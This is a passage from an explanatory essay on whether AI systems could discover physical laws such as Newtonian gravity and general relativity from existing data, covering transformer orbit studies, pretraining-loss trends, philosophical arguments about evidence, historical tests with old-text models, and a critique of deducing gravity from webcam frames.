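Three hundred bits is still too many for a blind search, but the search is much smaller if evidence can confirm parts of the theory along the way. If a reasoner can find the theory in ten stages of 30 bits, and the evidence confirms each stage before the next, it has to try only 10 × 2^30 candidates, or about 11 billion, which a laptop could do. A lot therefore depends on whether true theories have intermediate stages that evidence can confirm. The theory of gravity had one when Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which Newton explained with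 a force decades later.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, would take the same step. They simulated planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws, with orbits like those of known planets around other stars, and left out the planets' tiny pull on each other. They recorded the positions at regular intervals and trained the transformer to predict the next ones. The transformer was about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and trained for days on eight high-end chips. The training data contained 20 billion *tokens*, the units a transformer reads and writes, with one token for each coordinate.

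These data are enough to determine the law. Three successive positions, a time Δ*t* apart, give the planet's acceleration:

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δ*t*².

Anyone who calculates this at many distances from the sun will find that it points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance.

The transformer predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that it had not seen. Vafa and colleagues then trained it a little further on a few examples giving the force on a planet at each point, reasoning that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics would not need many. It predicted the forces badly. When they used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind its predictions, they got a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so nobody could work out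 the absolute size of the force from the positions alone. But the positions are enough to work out how the force weakens with distance, and the formulas bore no resemblance to Newton's.

They also devised a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. They train the network briefly on each of many small, made-up data sets in which the answer depends only on the true state of the system, then look at its answers to new inputs. In the board game Othello, for example, two sequences of moves can lead to the same position. A network that generalizes by position should give both sequences the same answer every time, and should often give different answers when the positions differ. The Othello networks instead tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, which was all their original task required. The orbit network also did poorly on its version of the test. Across the study, networks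 that did better on the probe also learned new tasks better.

### A map, some noise and a short memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and given every bin its own token. The network represents each token by a list of 768 numbers, which are random at first, so neighbouring bins start out no more alike than bins on opposite sides of the sun. The network has to learn from the data where the bins lie relative to each other.

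The network had learned only a rough map. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each coordinate from a weighted sum of the 768 numbers and got an *R*² of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect map and 0 no map at all. Even with that score, a circular orbit came out as four blurry clouds. Without an accurate distance between the planet and the sun, the network cannot calculate a force that depends on that distance.

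More data would have been a slow remedy. In smaller experiments with a point swinging back and forth along a line, the error in the map followed

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15,

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of training tokens. By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With 7,000 bins, the improvement slowed markedly as the data grew towards 100 million tokens, whereas cutting the bins to 128 made the map dramatically better.

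Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with raw coordinates, so the network didn't have to learn the map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked worse than bins. Small errors grow when a network predicts a whole orbit, because it must use its own predictions as input. To limit this, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. In their tests, the network was given the first 50 positions of a simulated ellipse and had to predict the other 50. With the noise, coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

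This network had become a good Kepler. It fitted an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continued the curve. To get Newton, Liu and colleagues shortened its memory so that it could see only the immediate past. The formula for acceleration, rearranged, shows why this might work:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δ*t*² × acceleration.

An orbiting body's next position can be predicted from its last two positions and the force on it. A network given only those two positions has too little of the orbit to fit an ellipse, and Liu and colleagues found that it came to represent the gravitational force internally.

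Liu and colleagues think such biases require little knowledge of the law, and in one respect they are plainly right. A short memory does not specify an inverse-square law, and choosing one memory length out of 1,000 takes at most 10 bits of information. Nearly every law in physics is smooth and depends only on the recent past, so the same biases would suit many problems. Earlier programs that rediscovered laws from data usually had much more specific physics built in.

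But they chose the memory length knowing that Newton's law needs only two positions. They also put the sun at the centre of the coordinates, gave it the same mass in every simulation, and knew which force to look for inside the network. Someone who didn't know the answer could not have picked the Newtonian network just by checking that it predicted orbits, because the Keplerian one did that too. A machine in that position could train one network for each memory length and see which still worked in a new situation, such as a planet with two suns, where the orbit is generally not an ellipse. Testing one design choice this way takes little computing, but twenty yes-or-no choices have about a million combinations. The machine would also need observations of a system with two suns.

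The orbit results in both studies apply to small networks that started with no knowledge. Vafa and colleagues also gave the force task to three large language models already trained on plenty of physics (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and these also failed to recover Newton's law. Those models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The work on the small networks does show that changing how a network takes in the data can help more than adding billions of examples.

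### Whether large models are getting more out of data

Kepler found the ellipse in one astronomer's naked-eye records of Mars, while the transformer used 20 billion tokens to learn to predict orbits. Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI systems are becoming less wasteful, but OpenAI published some relevant figures in November 2026. Its paper *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of its models after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. OpenAI tested the models on part of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The loss is also the compressed length of the test data per token, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the compressed code would be 23 percent shorter.

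GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. OpenAI began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the published results for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is seven times as fast.

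The change of pace is probably real, though its size is uncertain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the loss had barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The newsletter also reports a worry that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period, which could distort the older comparisons. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, but adds that the test set is small.

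A lower loss can come from a bigger model, more text or a better method. Researchers often describe the first two with a formula of this kind:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the part that no model of this kind can remove. In a 2022 fit, β was about 0.28, so halving the last term took about 12 times as much text. Better methods change *A*, *B* and the exponents. Working out how much more one model gets out of its data than another requires knowing *N* and *D* for each, and OpenAI published neither. *E* is also unknown, but some of it must come from the random keys and hashes that occur in any large body of code. Finzi and colleagues give these as examples of data with almost nothing to learn.

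OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only to a smaller extent to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues similarly in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. If so, the steep line partly reflects a backlog, and its slope should not be expected to last. Neither OpenAI nor gw says how much of the gain came from learning more per token.

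The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, isolates the effect of better methods more cleanly. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on standard hardware in the least time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup over 82 steps. Since the hardware and the task stayed the same, better methods account for the whole speedup. The contest measures training time, though, and a run that is 33 times faster has not necessarily used 33 times less text. The improvements were also slow to find. METR estimated that each one-percent speedup took about 16 hours of human work, and contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

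Pretraining loss also misses a large part of recent progress. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer points out that it does not depend on *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on an index that combines many tests of ability:

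| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored lower than o1 and o3. Most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 therefore came from what happened after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can improve a pretrained model's abilities, but it needs a way to score each attempt, and outside mathematics and coding, scoring can require the slow experiments Mukunda described.

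## Inventing a theory from evidence already collected

The methods in the last section all start from data and look for a rule that fits. The philosopher Karl Popper thought science never works this way. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he argued that no number of white swans can establish that all swans are white, though one black swan refutes it. He concluded that scientists guess at theories and then try to refute them. He left the question of how people come up with their guesses to psychologists, and denied that any logical method could produce new ones. He once began a lecture by telling students to take a pencil and write down what they observed. They asked what they were supposed to observe, which illustrated his point that people observe with a question already in mind.

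The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, applied this view to AI in his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012). He argued that the laws of physics allow a computer to think as people do, but that nobody would build such a computer by making machines extrapolate from past experience. Before 2000, he had seen thousands of calendars, all for years beginning with 19. He still expected the year after 1999 to begin with 20, because he knew how calendars work. He thought a machine that only continued past patterns would have predicted another 19.

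The calendar example is weaker than it looks, because a program that adds one to the year reproduces every past date and is simpler than one that keeps the 19 fixed and counts only the last two digits. A learner that prefers short programs would also have predicted 2000 after 1999. Deutsch's broader objection, that predicting is different from explaining, is harder to answer and has come up again in recent arguments about AI.

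Neither Popper nor Deutsch thought that a new experiment has to come before a new theory. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch considers the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. He argues that it isn't worth testing, because it doesn't explain how grass could do that. In his view, experiments are for choosing between good explanations that have survived every other kind of criticism. If he is right, a machine that is good at guessing and criticising explanations could do much of the work without a laboratory, and would need one only to choose between the explanations that remained.

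### The evidence behind a good guess

Yudkowsky thinks that a guess is worth testing only if we already have most of the evidence for it. His essay *Einstein's Arrogance* starts from the story that a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the 1919 eclipse measurements contradicted general relativity. Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

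Suppose there are 100 million possible theories, all equally probable, and one is true. A test that a false theory passes only once in a million times provides about 20 bits of evidence, but about a hundred false theories will still pass it. The true theory becomes more probable than all the others together at about 27 bits:

odds = 2^27 / 100,000,000 ≈ 1.3 to 1.

Another seven bits raise the odds to about 170 to 1. By this estimate, a physicist who has singled out the right theory already has about four fifths of the evidence needed to be almost certain of it. Yudkowsky adds that it would be a strange coincidence if Einstein had found just enough evidence to think of general relativity but too little to believe it. The same argument applies to a hunch, because a person needs information to pick one theory out of millions, even if they aren't aware of using it.

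The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists who are sure of their theories are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. For example, if the evidence narrows 100 million theories to 1,000, and 1,000 physicists each back a different one, one of them will be right, but nobody can tell which one before the test. The evidence supplies only 17 of the 27 bits, and the number of people guessing makes up the other 10. In a later essay, *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky replies that Einstein was right several times in a row, which is too often for chance. But he grants that people remember whoever got to the truth first, and that this was often the person who relied on the least evidence.

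A superintelligence would not need this kind of luck, because it could work on all 1,000 theories at once. It would still need ten more bits of evidence to choose between them, and if those bits are not in any existing record, somebody would have to collect them.

### What Einstein started with

General relativity is the favourite example on both sides, partly because Einstein collected no data for it. Physicists had known since Galileo that all bodies fall equally fast, and by the early twentieth century Loránd Eötvös had checked this to about one part in a billion. In Newton's theory, a falling body obeys

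(inertial mass) × (acceleration) = (gravitational mass) × *g*.

A body's inertial mass is how strongly it resists being pushed, and its gravitational mass is how strongly gravity pulls it. All bodies fall equally fast only if the two are equal, and Newton's theory gives no reason why they should be.

Einstein's special relativity, published in 1905, created a second difficulty because it rules out influences that travel faster than light, whereas Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds (each 1/3,600 of a degree) more per century than Newton's laws predict. They suspected that an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan, was the cause.

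In 1907 Einstein added the *equivalence principle*, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects. If a rocket pushes a closed box upwards through deep space, faster and faster, and someone inside lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor reaches both at the same moment. Nobody in the box could tell this apart from gravity. If the principle is right, it is no coincidence that gravity makes objects fall at the same rate. The principle also has a new consequence, which is that gravity must bend light. A ray of light crossing the box appears to curve downwards because the floor keeps speeding up, so the same must happen under gravity.

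In 1911 Einstein used the principle to calculate how much a ray of starlight would bend as it grazed the Sun:

2*GM* / (*c*²*R*) ≈ 0.87 arcseconds,

where *G* is Newton's gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the Sun's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. (He printed 0.83, because his figures for these quantities were slightly off.) The correct value is twice as large. His calculation allowed for gravity's effect on clocks but treated the space around the Sun as flat. The curvature of that space bends the light by the same amount again.

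### The wrong turn

The assumption of flat space later delayed Einstein by more than two years, as *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, recounts (Zahavy, 2026). In 1912 he realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces and turned to his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. They came very close to the right equations but dropped them because they thought the equations failed to give Newton's law for weak, unchanging gravity. The equations only seemed to fail because the two men had wrongly assumed that space is flat in such a gravitational field. In 1913 they published a draft theory with different equations, which Einstein spent two years defending.

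Yudkowsky wrote in *Einstein's Speed* that Einstein reasoned from his armchair for years without making a mistake that he needed evidence to correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in a comment that this was wrong. Einstein's draft theory gave much too small a drift for Mercury's orbit, which was one of the main reasons he gave it up. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

Einstein's principles had also left room for a rival. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a simpler theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity and made all bodies fall equally fast. The candidates gave these predictions:

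| Theory | Mercury's extra drift (arcseconds a century) | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, with light treated as falling particles | 0 | 0.87 |
| Nordström, 1913 | −7 | 0 |
| Einstein and Grossmann's draft, 1913 | 18 | 0.87 |
| General relativity, November 1915 | 43 | 1.75 |

On 18 November 1915, with his equations almost complete, Einstein calculated the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit and got 43 arcseconds per century without adjusting anything. In the same paper, he doubled his earlier prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight. He presented the final equations a week later.

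Existing evidence was therefore enough to find the theory, though pure reasoning would not have been. Little of that evidence came from the Mercury figure. Einstein quoted the astronomers' value as 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. If a false theory were equally likely to predict any drift from −100 to 100, it would have fallen within that margin of error one time in twenty, so the match provided little more than four bits of evidence. Four bits are enough to choose among a handful of theories, but not among millions. The principles had already ruled out most of the others, as Yudkowsky maintained.

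The episode also suggests how much time a faster mind could save. Einstein took eight years to get from the equivalence principle to the final equations, and spent much of that time learning geometry and defending a theory that rested on an error. A machine that could check that theory's assumptions in an afternoon would have saved most of that time without any new measurements.

### The eclipse

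On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the world waited eight years to test general relativity on new data, and that the wait didn't delay any real progress. The wait was actually about three and a half years, from 25 November 1915, when Einstein presented the final equations, to the eclipse of 29 May 1919. Eight years is the time between the eclipse and Einstein's 1911 paper, which predicted the wrong value for the bending of starlight.

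Astronomers had tried to measure the bending earlier. Rain spoiled an attempt in Brazil in 1912. In August 1914 a German expedition was in Crimea when the First World War broke out, and the Russians interned its members. If the expedition had succeeded, it would probably have measured a bending of about 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Einstein was then predicting. People might have taken this as a refutation of his theory. But Einstein might also have learned from it that his theory was missing something, more than a year before he worked it out, so an earlier experiment could have shortened the thinking.

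Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the 1919 measurements agreed precisely with the theory. The astronomers relied on two results, 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds, with stated errors of 0.12 and 0.30. They set aside a third result, 0.93, from an instrument that was out of focus. *Einstein's Speed* more carefully describes the measurement as too imprecise to be reliable.

They make a stronger case when they say that a civilisation with satellites could have tested general relativity in less than a day. The clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, which is easy to measure. But the first accurate atomic clock dates from 1955 and the first satellite from 1957. A superintelligence in 1915 could have thought of the test at once, but it would have had to build the clock and the satellite to carry it out.

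### Whether old data count

Mercury's drift was an old result, and many scientists give a theory less credit for explaining old results than for predicting new ones. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), written by a theoretical physicist who has helped to train AI models, defends this practice. The physicist argues that a theory of nature, unlike a mathematical proof, can be consistent and beautiful and still fail to describe our universe. An AI could produce a theory of quantum gravity that agrees with all existing data, but the theory would still have to be tested against new data.

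Yudkowsky and Soares reply that insisting on new observations is a crutch for a civilisation whose scientists fool themselves and sometimes cheat. They are right about the mathematics of evidence, because the formula for updating the odds depends on how probable the result was under each theory, not on when it was measured.

But the number of theories somebody has tried does matter. If a false theory has a one-in-twenty chance of matching Mercury's orbit, a physicist who tries twenty false theories should expect one of them to fit. A machine that tries a million theories needs about 20 more bits of evidence than one that tries a single theory, to offset the extra chances of a lucky fit. A fast searcher can therefore mistake a lucky fit for a true theory more easily than Einstein could. It can sometimes prevent this without new data, by setting aside part of the old data before it starts,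 searching with the rest, and testing against the part it set aside only once. That was impossible with Mercury, because there was only one number.

### Discovery without an error to correct

Zahavy argues that compression, the search for ever shorter descriptions of data, cannot explain the discovery of general relativity, because Newton's predictions of gravity were already nearly perfect and left almost nothing to compress. Many AI researchers, following Jürgen Schmidhuber, think of discovery as compression. On Zahavy's account, a neural network trained on Newton's predictions would have had an error close to zero, and so almost no gradient to push it towards a new theory. It would have accounted for Mercury's orbit as astronomers did, by adding a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. Curved spacetime would have looked like a step backwards, because it makes the description more complicated before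 it makes it simpler.

Zahavy divides reasoning into three kinds, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. *Deduction* works out what follows from given rules, *induction* finds patterns in many examples, and *abduction* invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy accepts that language models are good at the first two. He thinks a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, and could notice by itself that Newton's absolute time clashes with Maxwell's equations for light. In The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, a report on the paper, he also accepts that they can do everyday abduction, such as a doctor matching symptoms to a known disease. But he denies that they can invent the equivalence principle, because Einstein reached it by imagining how it would feel to fall, and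 a system that has only read text has nothing comparable to imagine with. He proposes giving AI simulated worlds in which it can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens.

Yudkowsky had in effect answered the point about compression years before, in *Einstein's Speed*. On his account, Einstein looked for a pattern in the other laws of physics and used it to predict what the law of gravity should be like. A learner that had to describe all of physics would have had something to compress, because Newton's gravity and special relativity contradict each other. It could keep both by adding a rule about when to use each, but that rule would make the description longer, as would every correction for Mercury's orbit. Replacing these with a single theory would have shortened the description only slightly at first, and Zahavy is right that a search that accepts only immediate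 improvements could miss it. But this objection applies to only one way of searching, and a machine that kept thousands of unpromising theories under consideration for a while would be less likely to get stuck.

The claim about imagination looks weaker. In a box that accelerates at a rate *a*, everything released accelerates toward the floor at *a*. In a gravitational field where inertial and gravitational mass are equal, everything falls at *g*. If *a* equals *g*, the two descriptions are the same, and anyone can see this from the equations without having experienced a fall. The equations don't show whether a machine would think to compare the two situations. Zahavy argues that it would not, but offers no experiment.

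### Prediction without theory

In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) worry more about what people build AI for than about what it can do. Astronomy began with tables and cycles that predicted eclipses without explaining them. It then moved to formulas that fit the data, such as Kepler's laws, and later to theories that derive those formulas from principles, such as Newton's. They argue that AI has gone in the opposite direction. Early programs such as BACON and Eureqa searched data for explicit equations. The best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, predict extremely well but don't produce equations.

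They sort discoveries into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They list AI examples of the first two, including an equation for the concentration of dark matter, but put a question mark for new frameworks, such as calculus or general relativity. They also worry that a system with no explicit theory cannot run into a contradiction that would force a rethink; its owners just retrain it when it makes mistakes.

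Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* uses Maxwell's equations to illustrate what an AI could miss if it only learned to predict existing data. In the nineteenth century, Maxwell replaced the separate laws of electricity and magnetism with a few short equations, which implied the existence of waves that nobody had detected and that later became the basis of radio. A system trained on the electrical measurements of the time might have predicted all of them perfectly without ever discovering radio.

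Shalyt and colleagues themselves attribute the trend to researchers' incentives and practical choices, not to a law of how AI must develop. Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, argues in *A conversation with Claude* that human scientists look for short laws because people can remember them and pass them on, and that nature may also contain useful patterns too complicated for anyone to write down. If protein folding is one of those patterns, AlphaFold lost nothing by lacking a formula. This is a good defence of AlphaFold, but it doesn't cover the case of radio. A predictor without a theory is reliable mainly in conditions like those in its data, so an AI that relied on one would need new measurements each time conditions were unfamiliar.

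An AI helped propose a theory of the kind they doubted. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page approach to quantum gravity in November 2026, after working extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It covers gravity in empty space, gives finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinite ones, and reproduces the known formula for the entropy of a black hole. Reactions were mixed. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt. A human physicist also led the work, so it is little evidence of whether an AI would have started it. Quantum gravity already had long-standing candidates in string theory and loop quantum gravity, and Science 2.0 notes that physicists lack the evidence to choose between them.

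Current models do extremely well at physics when someone else chooses the problem. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems, and that in some cases where it disagreed with the experts, the experts were wrong. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a check of 250 answers that standard tests had marked wrong, of which only 12 contained real physics errors. John Sous of Yale, who worked on that check, expects AI to do very well on any well-defined problem, however hard. He is less sure that it can encounter something confusing and build a model to explain it. Physicists often say that AI lacks "taste", the sense of which questions deserve the effort, and tests with an answer key cannot measure it.

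### Hiding the answer

At a summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could invent general relativity. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports that he would train the AI on everything humans knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at what Einstein found in 1915. He would count success as artificial general intelligence, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026).

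The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a library that stopped in 1911 would contain it, along with his first calculation of the bending of starlight. The machine would only have to do the later work, which Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do. A test of the leap he thinks impossible would need a library that ends before Einstein's 1907 article.

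*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later, so researchers can't run the test that way. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead disguise the problem by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms.

A small experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much disguising the cases can change a model's answers. In three historical cases and two invented ones, a model with 20 billion parameters saw two competing explanations of some findings and had to say which one reinterpreted them. One version used the real names. Another replaced every name but kept the figures showing how well each explanation fit the data, and the last removed those figures too.

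| Case | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

With the names replaced, the model did no better than chance (50 percent) on anything except relativity, which it recognised from the factor 1/√(1 − *v*²), whatever letters were used. Relativity is the example people most want to use, but it is also the hardest to disguise. Without the relativity trials, the model scored 17 out of 48 with the names replaced. It was small by the standards of 2026, and a stronger model might be able to reason its way to the answers, but it would also recognise more of the disguised theories.

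### Models that have read only old books

The cleaner way is to train a new model only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe doing this with 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was the largest of its kind that they knew of. They quote Hassabis's question, but talkie can't be used to answer it, because general relativity was published in 1915 and is in the training text.

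They tested it on computer programming, which really did come later. The model saw a few example programs in Python, a modern language, and had 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved far fewer problems than an identical model trained on web pages. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In the best case, it saw a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did better, but improvement was slow.

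Some later information got into even this library. Levine and colleagues built a filter to remove documents that contained anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws, and the final version contained some details of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern introductions and footnotes in old books, or a wrong date in a catalogue, can cause this. Levine and colleagues also added modern information when they trained the model to hold a conversation, because they used modern Claude models to judge its answers and chat with it. Information about Roosevelt does no harm to a test of physics, but one later physics textbook catalogued with too early a date would ruin it.

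*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 to test whether text from after the cutoff leaked into the training data. A model trained only on earlier text should assign lower probability to descriptions of events after its cutoff, and the historical models did. But an average over thousands of events cannot rule out that the training data included a single page about curved spacetime.

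Failure would be as hard to interpret as success, because models trained only on old text are currently far too weak to discover general relativity. Scanning errors make old text less useful for training. In Levine and colleagues' tests, models trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT, which nobody would expect to discover the theory. The models that might be capable enough have already been trained on text that describes it.

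Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 that researchers test models on discoveries too recent to be in their training data. Researchers could then use the strongest models without having to filter anything out of the training data, but discoveries as big as relativity come along perhaps once in a generation.

The wording of the question in such a test can also give away part of the answer. An examiner who indicates which of 1,000 accepted assumptions to doubt gives the machine about ten bits of the answer, and one who knows the answer can easily do this without noticing. Some researchers have proposed a stricter procedure, in which the machine's builders don't know in advance which discovery the examiners will choose. The machine may ask for experiments, and experts supply the results of any that were feasible at the time. Counting those requests would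 directly measure how far reasoning can replace experiments. Einstein made at least one such request when he urged astronomers in 1911 to measure the bending of starlight, and he finished general relativity without the result.

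## What watching cannot settle and experiments can

A photograph may hold enough bits to identify a short law, but only if those bits are relevant to the law. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) examines whether they are. The blogger and computational physicist titotal wrote it in reply to Yudkowsky's claim about the three webcam frames.

titotal grants the machine a good deal, including the ability to decode the picture format. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, patches of colour near its middle move further than those near its edge. Some patches vanish on one side and new ones appear on the other. That is enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. A few more frames make a constant acceleration very probable, and after that, as with Yudkowsky's alien pictures, each new one adds almost nothing.

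### Two apples side by side

In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other. But a film of two apples falling side by side shows them moving down at the same rate, and not towards each other. This looks like evidence against the theory to a viewer who has never heard of the Earth.

The apples do attract each other, but very weakly. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart,

force = *G* × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons,

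acceleration of each = force / 0.1 ≈ 2.7 × 10^−11 metres per second squared.

Two apples floating in empty space would each move about 1.3 nanometres in the first ten seconds and would meet after about 30 hours. titotal's post gives a tenth of a nanometre and five days because it treats the force as the acceleration instead of dividing it by the apple's mass, which makes the acceleration about ten times too small.

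The conclusion still holds, because an apple dropped from 1.2 metres moves only about 3 picometres towards its neighbour in the half second before it lands. That is a small fraction of the width of an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, it is about one three-hundred-millionth of a pixel.

Moving air would also hide the gravitational attraction between the apples. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times the attraction. Averaging over *n* films reduces random disturbances by a factor of √*n*, so it would take more than 10^19 films to reduce a disturbance that large to the size of the attraction. The disturbance also may not be random. Two apples side by side change the flow of air between them, which could push them slightly together in every film, and adding more films would not separate that push from gravity.

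### Other explanations of the fall

The film does show that things accelerate downwards at the same rate. Mutual attraction explains this if there is a huge mass below the frame, but so do other theories. The camera could be inside an accelerating rocket, like Einstein's box. The ground could pull on everything with the same strength at every height, or objects could carry some unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground.

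Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with distance instead of staying constant. Over a fall of two metres, this changes the apple's position by about 0.2 micrometres, which is too little for any webcam to detect. A pendulum clock three kilometres above the ground would lose about 40 seconds a day, which is easy to measure, but only if someone takes a clock to that height.

titotal adds that Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler theories, counts against Newton here, because his theory needs an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. This part of the argument is weak. A prior based on description length penalises long descriptions, not big objects, and the number 25 takes only five bits to write. A commenter replied in a similar spirit that planets are not a crazy idea once you have thought of masses attracting each other. The machine's real difficulty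 is that several short theories predict the same film.

### Cavendish's closed room

In 1798 Cavendish, in *Experiments to Determine the Density of the Earth*, described how he had measured the attraction between lead balls. He hung a six-foot wooden arm from a thin wire, with a two-inch ball at each end, and placed a lead weight of about 158 kilograms near each ball. The weights pulled on the balls with at most a fifty-millionth of the balls' own weight. (titotal mistakes this figure for the angle through which the arm turned. In the first trials the ends of the arm moved by about three quarters of an inch.)

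Cavendish worried most about heat. If one side of the case is warmer than the other, the air rises there and sinks on the other side, and the current moves the arm. The astronomer Cassini had found that he could disturb a compass needle by standing next to it, which Cavendish blamed on the same effect. He therefore shut the apparatus in a room, watched it through telescopes from outside, and moved the weights with a cord and pulley. He also took the lead weights off and moved only the iron rods that carried them. The arm shifted more than gravity could explain, so he suspected magnetism and replaced the iron with copper. He even rotated the spheres in case they had become magnetic, according to *June 1798* (2008), a history article from the American Physical Society.

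In the first full experiment, Cavendish moved the weights close to the balls, and the arm shifted by 14.3 divisions of his scale. When he moved them away, it went back by 14.1. A draught could push the arm at any time, but it was unlikely to come and go with the weights. By moving them on purpose, he could separate the effect of gravity from much stronger influences.

### What the commenters replied

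Several commenters thought that titotal had analysed the least informative part of the film. Light, shadows and colour depend on a lot of physics, and water drops on the apple bend light. One suggested that a machine might derive Maxwell's equations from the behaviour of light, and then relativity from those equations. Another thought the problem would be much easier with the apple's spectrum, the amount of light at each wavelength. titotal answered that a webcam records only three numbers for each pixel, through filters whose colours the machine doesn't know, and that three numbers aren't enough to reconstruct a spectrum. The commenter agreed that an ordinary colour picture would be much harder to use.

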